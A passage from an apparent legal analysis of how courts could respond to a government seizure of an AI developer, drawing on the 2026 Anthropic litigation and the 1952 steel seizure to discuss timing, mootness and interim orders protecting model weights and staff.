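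That is a good reason for a judge to take the claim seriously, but not to accept it untested. In the Anthropic case, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, swore on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim in another sworn statement, which discussed only the risk from updates. By August the government accepted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Department had installed it. A judge who had deferred to Michael on 17 March would have relied on a danger that the government soon stopped alleging. The D.C. Circuit did accept the concern about updates in September.

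The government would probably also ask the judge to leave the President's power undecided while he weighed the harms. If the President had cited a statute, the judge could rule on whether officials had met its conditions and avoid the constitutional question without favouring either side. If the President relied on inherent power alone, refusing an injunction would leave the Secretary in possession of the company and everything he could copy from it.

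### How a short seizure could outlast the courts

Waiting has a different effect when the seizure lasts only 60 days. The table uses the dates of the Anthropic litigation to show how far a similar lawsuit might get if the company sued on the day of the seizure.

| Event | Days after the lawsuit began |
|---|---:|
| Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| The injunction takes effect | 24 |
| The D.C. Circuit refuses interim relief | 30 |
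| *A 60-day seizure would end* | 60 |
| The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 71 |
| Lin grants a permanent injunction | 171 |
| The D.C. Circuit decides the case | 200 |

Although these courts were moving quickly, the D.C. Circuit would have heard argument after the Secretary had left, and even Lin's first order would have come too late to stop him from copying the weights. The steel companies faced a smaller version of this problem, since Sawyer could have raised wages before the Supreme Court ruled. But he had to announce a raise for it to take effect, whereas an official could copy the weights secretly.

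Returning the company would not bring back the researchers who had left, either. Some might come back, but others would have new jobs and shares they would lose by leaving. Once the seizure was over, the government could also argue that the case was moot. Courts sometimes decide a moot case anyway if the same dispute is likely to recur between the same parties, but a company could not count on that. Ramirez's suit over the training camp on his ranch ended without a ruling on legality after the soldiers left.

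Sending the company to the Court of Federal Claims would make the timing worse. Lawfare's discussion of disputes over cancelled federal funding notes that this route does not readily allow preliminary injunctions, so the government's action would probably stand while the case continued.

So a judge should be more suspicious of a request for a few weeks' delay when the government seizes an AI developer than in the 1952 steel case. The Supreme Court could leave the mills under Sawyer's control for a month because it could still return them in much the same condition. It would be much riskier to assume this about an AI developer.

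### Interim orders

A judge who was not ready to remove the Secretary could follow the Supreme Court's order of 3 May 1952, which left Sawyer in possession of the mills but froze the terms of employment. A similar order would have to protect several things that a steel company did not have, and each restriction would have a weakness.

The most urgent restriction would be a ban on copying the weights. The Secretary could still use the model on the company's own computers while the court considered the case. But the order would have to come within hours, and in 1952 Holtzoff refused even a temporary restraining order on the first day. The government would also have a practical objection, because military networks cut off from the internet cannot use a model that stays in a commercial data centre.

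If officials already had copies, the judge could order them to keep the files in a named facility, record everyone who used them, share nothing from them with contractors who compete with the company, and destroy the copies when the seizure ended. A technical expert with a security clearance could inspect the records and report to the judge. The expert could confirm that the known copies were gone, but not that no others existed. The judge could punish an official who broke the order, but could not make a leaked file secret again.

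A freeze on the terms of employment would follow the 1952 order most closely. It would stop the Secretary from cutting pay, dismissing researchers or moving them to military projects. In 1952 the Secretary could make changes if the companies and the union agreed, but most AI researchers have no union, so the Secretary would now need each person's consent. A complete freeze could do harm by blocking raises the company might need to give to keep people with better offers. The judge should therefore restrict the Secretary and leave the company free to pay retention bonuses, though researchers could still resign.

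The judge could also forbid the Secretary to change the model's training or safety rules, and order him to preserve an untouched copy of the weights. The government could quote the D.C. Circuit, which said in its September opinion that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning models that never receive updates. The company would also have reason to worry about a freeze on all development, since its rivals would keep training. An order that let the company continue its own work would reduce that harm, but the Secretary would have to leave enough computers and staff for the work, and a judge would find it hard to supervise how he divided them.

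Finally, a judge could end the Secretary's control while leaving the government other ways to get what it needed. The order that Lin (2026) issued with her March opinion similarly blocked the measures against Anthropic but let the Department take any lawful action that had been open to it before them, including changing suppliers. In a seizure case, the Secretary could still buy access to the model or, while the Defense Production Act remained in force, place a priority order for it. That would meet much of the claimed military need if the company was willing to sell. It would help far less if the government had seized the company for refusing to allow particular military uses. A similar refusal began the Anthropic dispute.
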